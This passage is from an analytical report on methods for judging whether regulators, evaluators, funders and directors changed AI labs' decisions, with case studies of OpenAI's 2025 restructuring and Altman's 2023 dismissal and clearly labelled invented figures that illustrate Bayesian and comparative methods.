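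Investors' reactions favour the view that OpenAI gave up little. NBC DFW reported that about a week after the announcement, SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said that "nothing has really changed" and that SoftBank had expected the new plan. Sam Altman told reporters that the new structure was "well over the bar" for raising money. In an interview for *Emergency pod*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer with Not for Private Gain, also denied that there had been a big shift. The denial is more credible because Whitmer could have claimed a victory, but Whitmer also had a reason to play down the change, which was to keep the attorneys general and the public pressing OpenAI.

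Microsoft, OpenAI's most important backer, was less relaxed than other investors and had not approved the plan in May. It agreed in October after negotiating new terms. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had by then contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

How much OpenAI gave up depends on what the new plan is compared with. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, called it "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Goto was comparing it with the December plan. Both descriptions can be reasonable if Taylor was thinking of who appoints the directors and Goto was thinking of ordinary shares with no cap on profits. Compared with the December plan, the nonprofit regained the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s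 Nonprofit Era* explains that the nonprofit also lost the claim it had under the 2019 structure to all profits above the caps, and got a 26% stake instead.

Nonprofit control also means less when the same people sit on both boards. In October 2025, a critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the company. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card*, written by campaigners, found that nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors were also directors of the company. It judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements "but not the intent".

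The evidence on Musk's influence is mixed. In April 2025 California refused to let Musk sue on the state's behalf, so Bonta was evidently not adopting Musk's case as his own. In May 2026 an advisory jury cleared OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, 2026). But the suit may still have worried directors in 2025, when they didn't know how it would end.

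Musk may also have influenced OpenAI by trying to buy it. Hairsine reports Taylor's testimony that a consortium led by Musk's company xAI made a formal takeover offer in February 2025. The campaigners cited the $97.4 billion offer when they asked California to value the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the offer was irrelevant because the nonprofit was not giving up control. Keeping control therefore spared OpenAI an argument about what control was worth, which is a possible motive for the reversal. But good lawyers would have made the same point whatever the board's reasons were.

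On this record, the attorneys general probably contributed to the reversal, and the campaigners probably helped them, but the evidence does not establish that the attorneys general forced it. A smoking gun would be a board paper from April 2025 in which OpenAI's lawyers warned that the states would sue unless the nonprofit stayed in control. Its absence from the public record means little, since such advice would be secret anyway. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has since subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice has also sued the company, but neither action shows what the states threatened in 2025.

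### From likelihood ratios to a probability

An investigator can combine these judgements using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. It is simplest to use odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Let H be the hypothesis that if the attorneys general had not been reviewing OpenAI's plans, the company would not have announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control. Every figure below is invented to show the method.

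| Evidence | Chance if H is true | Chance if H is false | Ratio | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (the prior) | | | | 40% |
| OpenAI credited the attorneys general | 78% | 60% | 1.3 | 46% |
| OpenAI accepted the October terms | 60% | 20% | 3 | 72% |
| SoftBank was unconcerned | 56% | 80% | 0.7 | 65% |

The prior of 40% gives odds of 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.3, 3 and 0.7 gives odds of 1.82, which is a probability of 1.82 / 2.82, or about 65%.

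This result depends heavily on the ratio of 3. A ratio of 1.5 would lower the final probability to 48%, and a ratio of 6 would raise it to 78%. There is a good argument for the lower ratio. The attorneys general had the same legal powers in October whatever had caused the reversal in May, and could have demanded similar terms from a company that had changed its plan because of Musk. At a ratio of 1, the October terms would not be evidence about what caused the May reversal, and the final probability would be 38%, slightly below the prior.

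To get from 65% to 95%, an investigator would need a new, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 10. Another friendly press release would have a ratio far below that, but the secret board paper might have one high enough.

### Should anyone put numbers on this?

The most obvious objection to the calculation is that readers may mistake "65%" for a measurement, when it only summarizes someone's guesses. Supporters can reply that an investigator who writes "the attorneys general probably made the difference" has made the same guesses without revealing them. With numbers, a critic can say which guess is wrong and see how much it changes the result. Ranges also make the uncertainty clear. If the three ratios could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5, from 1.5 to 6 and from 0.5 to 0.9, the final probability could be anywhere from 35% to 84%. An honest investigator would publish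 that range, even though it makes the conclusion much less impressive.

The prior is hard to defend because there is no large set of similar decisions from which to calculate it. Starting from 20% instead of 40% would give a final probability of 41%, and starting from 60% would give 80%. The evidence here is too weak to bring people with different priors to similar final probabilities. An investigator can still publish the three ratios and let readers apply them to their own priors.

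"H is false" also covers several different explanations. Suppose SoftBank's calm was 95% likely if OpenAI had never needed to remove the nonprofit's control, but only 50% likely if the campaigners or Musk had forced a real retreat. The average is 80%, as in the table, only if we give the first explanation two thirds of the probability that H is false. If we give it one third, the average falls to 65% and the ratio rises from 0.7 to 0.86. The investigator can make this choice explicit by giving each rival explanation its own prior and likelihoods. That takes more work, and it still leaves out any explanation nobody has thought of. TASO passes on a useful check for missing explanations: ask whether the list includes ones based on power, institutional constraints, social norms and legitimacy.

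Investigators may also choose ratios that produce the answer they want, especially when they already know the evidence. The best protection is to write down the expected traces and their likelihoods in advance. That is no longer possible for OpenAI's reversal, because anyone who studies it now already knows what happened in October. The next best protection is to have people who disagree about the case set the ratios separately, and to publish all their answers.

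Multiplying the ratios can give a badly wrong result if the pieces of evidence are not independent. OpenAI credited the attorneys general in Taylor's introduction to the announcement, in Altman's letter to employees, in remarks to the press and in the lawyers' letter to California. Counting these as four pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.3 each would raise the final probability from 65% to 80%, although the last three repeat the first. TASO asks for independent streams of evidence because several documents from one source can agree and all be misleading. Mahoney's argument for adding up weak tests also fails here, because a false explanation that passes one of these tests will pass the other three.

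Bayes' rule can handle dependent evidence if the investigator asks a different question about each new item. Instead of asking how likely the item is under each explanation, the investigator asks how likely it is given the evidence already counted:

combined ratio = ratio for the first item × ratio for the second item, given the first.

Once we have counted the announcement, Altman's letter has a ratio of about 1, because OpenAI would have given its employees the same account whether or not it was true. Delaware's statement that it had prompted the change comes from a different organisation, so we give it a ratio slightly above 1. But OpenAI and Delaware had negotiated with each other for months, and both gained from presenting the result as cooperation, so the two sources are far from independent.

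## Can an effect be estimated by comparing labs?

Process tracing uses a lab's own records to infer the counterfactual. Another approach is to compare the lab with others. If an outsider influenced only that lab, the others may show what it would have done anyway. Economists often use such comparisons to study factories and states, but they are much harder here because there are so few labs.

### Subtracting what happened elsewhere

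Suppose an outside evaluator starts working with Lab A at the start of 2025 and later wants to know whether the work led the lab to test its models for longer. The table gives invented figures for the average number of days each lab spent on safety tests before releasing a model.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (evaluator arrives in 2025) | 20 | 24 | 40 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| C | 30 | 36 | 50 |
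| D | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| Average of B, C and D | 24 | 24 | 30 |

Lab A added 16 days between 2024 and 2025. But the other labs added 6 days on average, perhaps because new models take longer to test. The method known as difference-in-differences subtracts the other labs' change from Lab A's:

(40 − 24) − (30 − 24) = 10 days.

The labs don't need to start at the same level, because the method compares only changes. It assumes that without the evaluator, Lab A's testing would have grown by as many days as the other labs' average. Economists call this assumption parallel trends, and *Splash! Robustifying Donor Pools for Policy Studies* (2023) warns that it may be hard to defend in many real settings. Nobody can check it for 2025, but an analyst can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. They weren't parallel here, because Lab A added 4 days between 2023 and 2024 while the others' average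 stayed at 24. Lab A was already increasing its testing, so 10 days probably overstates the evaluator's effect.

### Building a better comparison

The simple average includes Lab D, which was cutting its tests while Lab A was extending them. The synthetic control method uses a weighted average instead. The analyst chooses the weights so that the average of the uninfluenced labs matches the influenced lab as closely as possible over the period before the influence began.

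Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed the synthetic control method for events that affect one large unit, such as the tobacco control programme that California adopted in 1988. No other state closely resembles California, but a combination of several might. Abadie argues in *Using Synthetic Controls* (2021) that such a combination is often a better comparison than any single unit.

In the invented table, a mix of half Lab B and half Lab C gives 20 days in 2023 and 24 days in 2024, exactly the same as Lab A. Lab D gets a weight of zero. In 2025 the mix gives 34 days, so the estimated effect is

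40 − (0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 50) = 6 days.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, which prevents the analyst from extrapolating beyond what the other labs did. Readers can also see which labs the estimate depends on, so a critic who thinks Lab C is a poor comparison can say why.

The method assumes that the match would have continued without the evaluator. The Tax Policy Center's *The synthetic control method as a tool* adds that the event must not affect the comparison units, and that the affected unit must lie within their range. If Lab A had tested for 60 days in 2024, no mix of labs that tested for 36 days or fewer could have matched it. This makes the method hard to use for the most careful labs. OpenAI, for example, had the highest score on the 2023 White House commitments, so no weighted average of the other companies' scores could have matched it.

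An exact match over two years could also be luck. Someone studying a state may have decades of earlier figures, but most labs published their first safety frameworks in 2023 or later.

### What twelve labs can show

The evaluator still needs to know whether a gap of 6 or 10 days could have appeared without any influence. A permutation or placebo test checks this by estimating an effect for each of the other labs in turn, as if it had been the influenced one. In the table, difference-in-differences gives Lab C an "effect" of 7.3 days although nobody influenced it, which makes Lab A's 10 days look less remarkable.

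Lab A has the largest increase of the four. If the evaluator had no effect and each lab was equally likely to come top, this would happen one time in four, so the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there was no effect) is 0.25. It rises to 0.5 if we count falls as well as rises, because the same calculation gives Lab D an "effect" of minus 14 days.

If an outsider influenced one of twelve labs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083, however much that lab changed. Researchers usually want 0.05 or less, which would take at least twenty labs. If the outsider influenced two of the twelve, the smallest possible p-value is 1/66, or about 0.015, because twelve labs form (12 × 11) / 2 = 66 possible pairs. The p-value is that small only if the two influenced labs together show a bigger effect than any other pair. The calculation treats every pair as equally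 likely to have been influenced, which is wrong if evaluators choose labs that are about to improve.

*Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (Lei and Sudijono, 2024) offers a refined version of the test that can give useful results with a smaller sample than the usual test needs. It does not solve the problem of differences between the labs.

Conventional statistical tests can be much more misleading. *Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports a simulation with one treated unit, 100 untreated units and no treatment effect. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so 84% of the time. The standard formula cannot estimate how much treated units vary when there is only one, and in effect treats that variation as zero. With five treated units, the false alarm rate was still 15%.

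Alvarez and colleagues review methods that get the missing information from elsewhere. Some use the variation among untreated units, which requires assuming that the treated unit varies in a similar way. Others use the treated unit's own history, which typically has to be long and stable. AI labs have short histories, and their models and practices change a lot from year to year.

If an outside influence reaches every lab at once, as the White House Accord nearly did, there is no comparison group. An analyst can then compare only the years before and after, and even that is difficult if labs act before a law or agreement applies. The evidence is slightly better when the influence reaches labs at different times, because each lab can serve as a comparison until it is reached.

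Comparing even a few labs can weaken a claim of influence. Suppose a campaign group says it persuaded one lab to add a safeguard, but five labs it never contacted added the same safeguard in the same quarter. The group would then need strong evidence from inside the lab to show that its work mattered.

### Confounders that a comparison does not remove

Comparing labs removes the effect of anything that changes all of them equally. If someone publishes a new way to get past safeguards and every lab responds with an extra week of testing, that week doesn't change the difference between the labs. But if something other than the outside influence affects the influenced lab more than the others, the result can be mistaken for the effect of that influence.

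A jump in capability, for example, may bring a lab new safeguards and outside evaluators at the same time, even if neither caused the other. The lab with the most advanced model is likely to be the first to cross a threshold in its own safety framework, and so the first to need stronger safeguards. It is also the lab that outside evaluators most want to examine.

Incidents can prompt an outsider and a lab's own engineers to act at the same time. They can also mislead because an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study of American chemical companies by King and Lenox, found that poor performers tended to improve faster the following year. King and Lenox suggest that this may partly be random, since a company that has an accidental release one year will look better the next if it doesn't have another. Similarly, an outsider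 who steps in after a lab's worst year will probably see an improvement whatever the outsider does.

Employees who worry about safety may press their managers for a safeguard and also talk to campaigners. A campaign may then concentrate on the lab where staff were already persuading managers to adopt the safeguard.

Customers can have the same effect. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, note that a reputation for safety can help a company attract customers, partners and talented staff. A lab that wants to sell to hospitals might both hire outside evaluators and strengthen its safeguards to win their business.

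Finally, if careful labs are the most likely to accept oversight, it will look more effective than it is, but selection can also make it look less effective. King and Lenox found that companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the industry's voluntary programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its protection. A lab might likewise invite evaluators because it has just had a scandal. An analyst therefore cannot correct for selection by lowering every estimate.

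With a large dataset, an analyst can measure such factors and adjust for them. With twelve labs and five confounders, even a simple model would have to estimate seven numbers from twelve cases: one for each confounder, one for the influence and one for the starting level. The analyst would also need to measure staff pressure at each lab, and outsiders rarely have the data to do that.

### When labs respond to one another

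Both methods assume that influencing one lab does not change what the others do. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. AI companies have made interference more likely by making parts of their safety frameworks depend on one another's behaviour.

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards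 more protective than the other developer's.

Anthropic had a similar clause. Google DeepMind's September 2025 clause allowed weaker security for a model if its capabilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon said only that they compared their models with tools already available, which might include competitors' models. Some of these policies, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

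Suppose investors persuade Lab B to release a model with weaker safeguards, and Lab A then uses a competitor clause to weaken its own by the same amount. The gap between the labs stays the same, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of zero, even though the investors' influence weakened safeguards at both. Similarly, a director who talks Lab B out of the release may protect the safeguards at both labs, and the comparison will show none of the benefit.

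Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If an evaluator persuades Lab A to test for 10 more days, and Lab B cuts its tests by 4 days to win Lab A's impatient customers, comparing the labs gives an estimated effect of 14 days, although together they added a net 6 days of testing.

Williams and colleagues warn that competitor clauses could start a race to the bottom, in which one careless company leads the others to lower their safeguards suddenly. Standards could also slip through many small changes that each look harmless. Many safeguards are confidential, so companies cannot easily check a rival's, and a lab might respond to a weakening that never happened.

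The usual remedy, according to *A robust regression approach to synthetic control with interference* (2024), is to leave out any comparison units that the event may have affected. This weakens the test considerably when there are so few labs. Suppose six of twelve labs have competitor clauses and an outsider influences one of those six. Dropping the other five leaves seven labs and raises the smallest possible p-value from 1/12 (0.083) to 1/7 (0.14). The paper's alternative requires little knowledge of which units the event affected, but it assumes that the event affected only a few of them. That is doubtful for AI labs, which watch one another closely.

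### Random workplace inspections

Researchers can estimate the effect of inspections much better when an agency chooses at random which firms to inspect, because the inspected firms are then no more likely than others to have been about to improve. California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in high-injury industries this way. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

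Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* was not a full randomised trial, however, and a US Department of Labor review rated its causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the inspected firms, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on features such as industry and region, then used difference-in-differences. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the parallel trends assumption far more credible than it was in the invented table.

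The same researchers later studied a federal programme that used a real lottery to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* reports the results for 13,251 workplaces. Being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% on average over the inspection year and the next three years (p = 0.07). The lottery did not completely separate the groups, because only about 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, as were 24% of the others within the following three years.

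The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. This figure is for an inspection rather than a place in the lottery, and covers a longer period. If it takes thousands of workplaces to detect an effect of a few per cent, twelve labs are too few to detect a similar one.

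### Voluntary programmes in the chemical industry

Chemical companies' voluntary programmes resemble the early AI safety frameworks more closely than inspections do. The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt codes with more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

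King and Lenox compared members with non-members using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. The law required these facilities to report their toxic emissions. King and Lenox weighted the emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same sector.

Members of Responsible Care reduced their emissions relative to their sector more slowly than non-members. A simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look very successful, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50% over the period. The difference between members and non-members was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test drew on limited data because only companies that joined or left during the period could inform the estimate. The study therefore provides no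 evidence that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, but it doesn't firmly establish that the programme slowed them down.

Interference may also have affected the result. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have directed critics' attention towards companies outside the programme. If so, it reduced pollution by non-members, which made members look worse by comparison.

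In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. The goals were a 33% reduction by 1992 and a 50% reduction by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for dropping out. According to the EPA, releases had fallen by 50% by 1994, a year early.

*Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases* (Bi and Khanna, 2008) gives several other possible reasons for the fall. An international treaty was already phasing out two of the chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer, and companies expected stricter rules on the rest. The 1988 baseline also let companies claim credit for cuts they had made before the programme existed.

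Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, tried to correct for participants having chosen to join. They studied 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Of these facilities, 126 had also made their own commitment. Releases fell by 46.3% at the committed facilities and by 42.8% at the others. They predicted each facility's probability of joining from characteristics such as its size, and used that prediction to separate the effect of joining from the reasons for it. They found no significant effect in two of their three main models, but a significant reduction in the third, which accounted for government inspections.

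Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found the opposite, that participating facilities cut their releases significantly faster than others. When Vidovic and Khanna applied the method from an earlier draft of that study to their own data, they found weak evidence that participants had increased their releases. EPA (2016) describes the evidence on national voluntary programmes as mixed. Researchers disagreed about whether the programme worked even though they had thousands of facilities to study and companies were legally required to report their emissions.

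### What carries over to AI labs

The most useful lesson for AI is to keep records on the organisations that did not take part. The 46.3% cut at committed facilities is weak evidence that committing made a difference, because uncommitted facilities achieved a 42.8% cut. Anyone who reports that labs improved after signing a pledge should also report what happened at labs that did not sign, if there are any.

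The findings themselves transfer less well. The chemical studies give reason to doubt that voluntary commitments without checks will change much, but King and Lenox caution that Responsible Care is only one case. They contrast it with the nuclear industry's programme, which another researcher had judged highly successful. That programme covered fewer companies, which competed less and had a regulator who could punish them. AI labs are also few, but they compete fiercely. The inspection studies are better evidence for government inspections than for evaluators who work inside a lab by agreement, because those evaluators have no legal power over the lab.

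Even a reliable average effect across AI labs would be a poor guide to the effect on any one lab. In the federal inspection programme, the benefits varied so much between workplaces that Johnson and colleagues calculate the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting those where inspections would help most.

The lack of data is easier to fix than the small number of labs. Researchers studying other industries could count injuries using compensation claims and measure emissions using a public register, but nobody keeps a similar yearly count of how often each lab's safeguards fail. Legislators could require labs to report such figures in a standard form.

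Evaluators could also randomise within a lab. Suppose a lab has forty internal AI tools and an outside team has time to review twenty. If the team chose the twenty at random, it could compare how often safeguards failed in the reviewed and unreviewed tools. There are more than 100 billion ways to choose twenty tools out of forty, so the small number of labs would no longer limit how small the p-value could be. But the lab's engineers might apply what they learned to the unreviewed tools, which would hide some of the benefit. The experiment would also measure only the effect of reviewing a tool, not whether the team could persuade the lab's board to delay a release.

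## What can funders and board members show when the record is confidential?

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, several years before his work with METR on safety frameworks. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

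Open Philanthropy also said in advance how it would judge the result. It planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the term. The first question it listed was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

Karnofsky's aims make it hard to tell whether his seat on OpenAI's board made a difference. OpenAI already employed Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two safety researchers who advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky. They would probably have pushed for alignment research whoever sat on the board, and their presence may have helped attract Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's alignment research after 2017 is therefore weak evidence that the board seat had an effect.

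### What people later said about the seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because of his wife's role at Anthropic. People later argued online about what the seat had achieved. Someone on the funder's side, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, said that he had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The same person warned that counterfactual influence in a boardroom is hard to establish. The account describes Karnofsky's actions but does not identify anything OpenAI did differently as a result.

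Another participant remembered hearing someone say that the seat had led to positive changes that a confidentiality agreement kept that person from describing. This is hearsay, and it doesn't identify the changes.

A third participant thought the grant had been worthwhile because OpenAI promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment. But Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and the participant did not suggest how his work might have led to the promise. The promise also covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023, which another participant expected to be a tiny fraction of what the company would have by 2027.

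### No grant, or a grant without a seat

Supporters and critics of the grant often have different counterfactuals in mind. In one, Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI nothing. In the other, it gives the money but gets no seat. The total effect of the grant on any outcome is the sum of two parts:

effect of the grant and seat together = effect of adding the seat to the money + effect of the money alone.

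Supporters of the grant usually talk about Karnofsky's board seat, while critics talk about the money. Both could be right, since Karnofsky might have made OpenAI more careful while the money helped it move faster.

The person on the funder's side saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant, since it had already been running for more than a year. This person thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have brought forward the fundraising round and the for-profit arm that it launched in 2019. Its first donors might instead have given more. If OpenAI would otherwise have turned to investors sooner, the grant may have slowed it down, as this person hoped.

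Critics replied that without Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from someone else, or do less research. One of them compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. In this model, the effect of the grant depends on how much other money OpenAI had. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and everyone else gave over $90 million. If those figures include the grant, it was a little over a fifth of roughly $135 million. The chance of at least one breakthrough would be 74% with $135 million and 65% with $105 million. But if OpenAI could also have called on the $1 billion that its first backers had pledged, an extra $30 million would barely have changed the chance of a breakthrough.

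The model is crude. The person on the funder's side objected that labs can raise money with a good story and small milestones, and don't need a breakthrough first. Still, the critics need evidence that other money was scarce and the supporters that it was available, and both sides offered only recollection and general experience of how start-ups raise money.

One supporter of the grant thought its main downside might be that it served as an endorsement, which encouraged people worried about AI risk to work at OpenAI. A critic replied that the more important danger was that the grant might have sped up AI development. The supporter answered that these employees might have sped up progress by six months to three years, that the effect of the money was tiny by comparison, and that most of them would have worked there without the grant. An evaluator should therefore count only those whom the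 grant persuaded to join or stay, and would have to ask employees whether it did.

The second counterfactual, a grant without a seat, isolates what Karnofsky gained from being a director. It is somewhat artificial, because Open Philanthropy said its case for the grant depended on the partnership. A more realistic alternative is a smaller grant for safety research, which OpenAI had first asked about. Karnofsky could still have visited, given advice and introduced people. The seat added a vote and a right to see board papers, so to credit it with a change, an evaluator would need to find a decision in which one of these mattered.

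### What silence means when the record is secret

Nobody has published an example of such a decision. The more likely an example would have been to become public, the more its absence counts as evidence against Karnofsky having had influence.

Suppose real influence would leave a visible trace 80% of the time, and a false claim would come with a misleading trace 5% of the time. The likelihood ratio for finding no trace is then (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.05), or about 0.21. Now suppose secrecy cuts the two rates to 10% and 1%. The ratio becomes (1 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.91.

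| Record | Chance of a trace if the influence was real | Chance if the claim is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.21 |
| Secret | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.91 |

Someone who initially thought the claim was 50% likely would lower that to 17% after finding no trace of influence in an open record, but only to 48% after finding none in a secret one. The lack of a trace from a confidential boardroom therefore barely counts against the claim. A trace that does emerge is still strong evidence, because secrecy hides misleading traces as well as real ones.

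For the same reason, a director cannot use confidentiality as evidence of success. A director who lost every argument must keep the same silence as one who won them all, and confidentiality can hide harm as well as benefits.

A statement that benefits exist but must stay secret is only slightly better evidence than silence. Suppose funders and board members would make the statement 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were not, perhaps because they sincerely overrate their own side's work. Hearing it from them then multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. If we know of it only from a listener who would report it 90% of the time if someone had made it and 20% of the time if nobody had, the multiplier falls to 0.62 / 0.48, or about 1.3.

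A lack of evidence tells us more once someone with legal powers has searched the record, provided the search covered the right subject. The lawyers in Musk's case against OpenAI wanted evidence about the company's promises and the dismissal of its chief executive, so a lack of exhibits about Karnofsky's advice in 2018 would tell us little.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

That lawsuit did open up the record of another boardroom dispute. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors voted to remove him. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts that Altman returned five days later, after employees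 protested. Toner and McCauley then lost their seats.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so, but they could not make the decision last because the company depended on people who had no vote. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

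Sutskever's testimony also shows when a single seat can matter. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. In his deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several left in quick succession. If the removal needed a majority of the six directors, each of the four votes for it was necessary. A year earlier, a single sympathetic director could have achieved nothing by voting against Altman.

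Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy, and one observer speculated that Karnofsky had recommended her as his successor on the board. If he did, and if the board would otherwise have chosen someone friendlier to Altman, Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was a distant cause of Altman's dismissal. There is no public evidence for either condition. Even with such evidence, Open Philanthropy could not take credit for the dismissal without also accepting some responsibility for what followed. The day after the dismissal, one defender of the grant worried that Altman would return and remove the safety-focused directors, and two of the directors who had voted against him soon left the board.

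The most influential person in the affair may have been Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. She supplied most or all of the screenshots in the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors. She became interim chief executive when they dismissed Altman, and then worked to bring him back. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she was the wind. Because Murati was not a director, an evaluator who looked only at the board's votes would have missed her influence.

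It is less clear that the dismissal was about safety. Newsday (2026) reports that Toner testified there was no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. This bears on safety indirectly, because directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them cannot judge whether a model is ready for release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays a more specific accusation: Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. This accusation would fit a claim that the directors acted to protect that review, but Toner's account suggests it was one complaint among many.

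The memo might never have become public. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, but it later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. In December 2023, the lack of a public written complaint from a senior executive did not mean that none existed.

### How far to trust people with something at stake

Almost everyone who knows what happens in a boardroom has an interest in how others see it, so an evaluator who ignored interested witnesses would have almost nobody to ask. It is better to look for statements that a witness's interests don't easily explain.

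Admissions against interest are the most obvious kind of evidence. Sutskever testified that he still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, yet he stood by his view that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". That makes his testimony more credible, but not much more, because he had also founded a competing lab. His statement that the board rushed the dismissal because it was inexperienced is a better example, since he was one of the directors responsible.

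By contrast, Altman would have testified that "I was not trying to deceive the board" (quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*) whether or not it was true, so this statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The same caution applies to the person on the funder's side who conceded that influence in a boardroom is hard to establish. The concession gave up the chance to claim credit, but the person was answering critics who suspected that the grant had done harm, and that charge is also harder to prove if influence is hard to establish.

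Statements made before the outcome was known deserve extra weight because the speaker could not yet adapt them to it. For example, the 2017 announcement is good evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted from the board seat. According to it, OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the grant. Years later, the person on the funder's side remembered Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in. The two accounts are compatible, but they leave different impressions of who wanted the partnership more. The earlier account is the better guide because few people in 2017 were accusing Open Philanthropy of having sped OpenAI up. However, it isn't neutral, since OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication.

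Sutskever's memo is better evidence of why he wanted Altman removed than anything he could say in court two years later, but it is much weaker evidence that its accusations were true, because he wrote it to persuade the directors to act.

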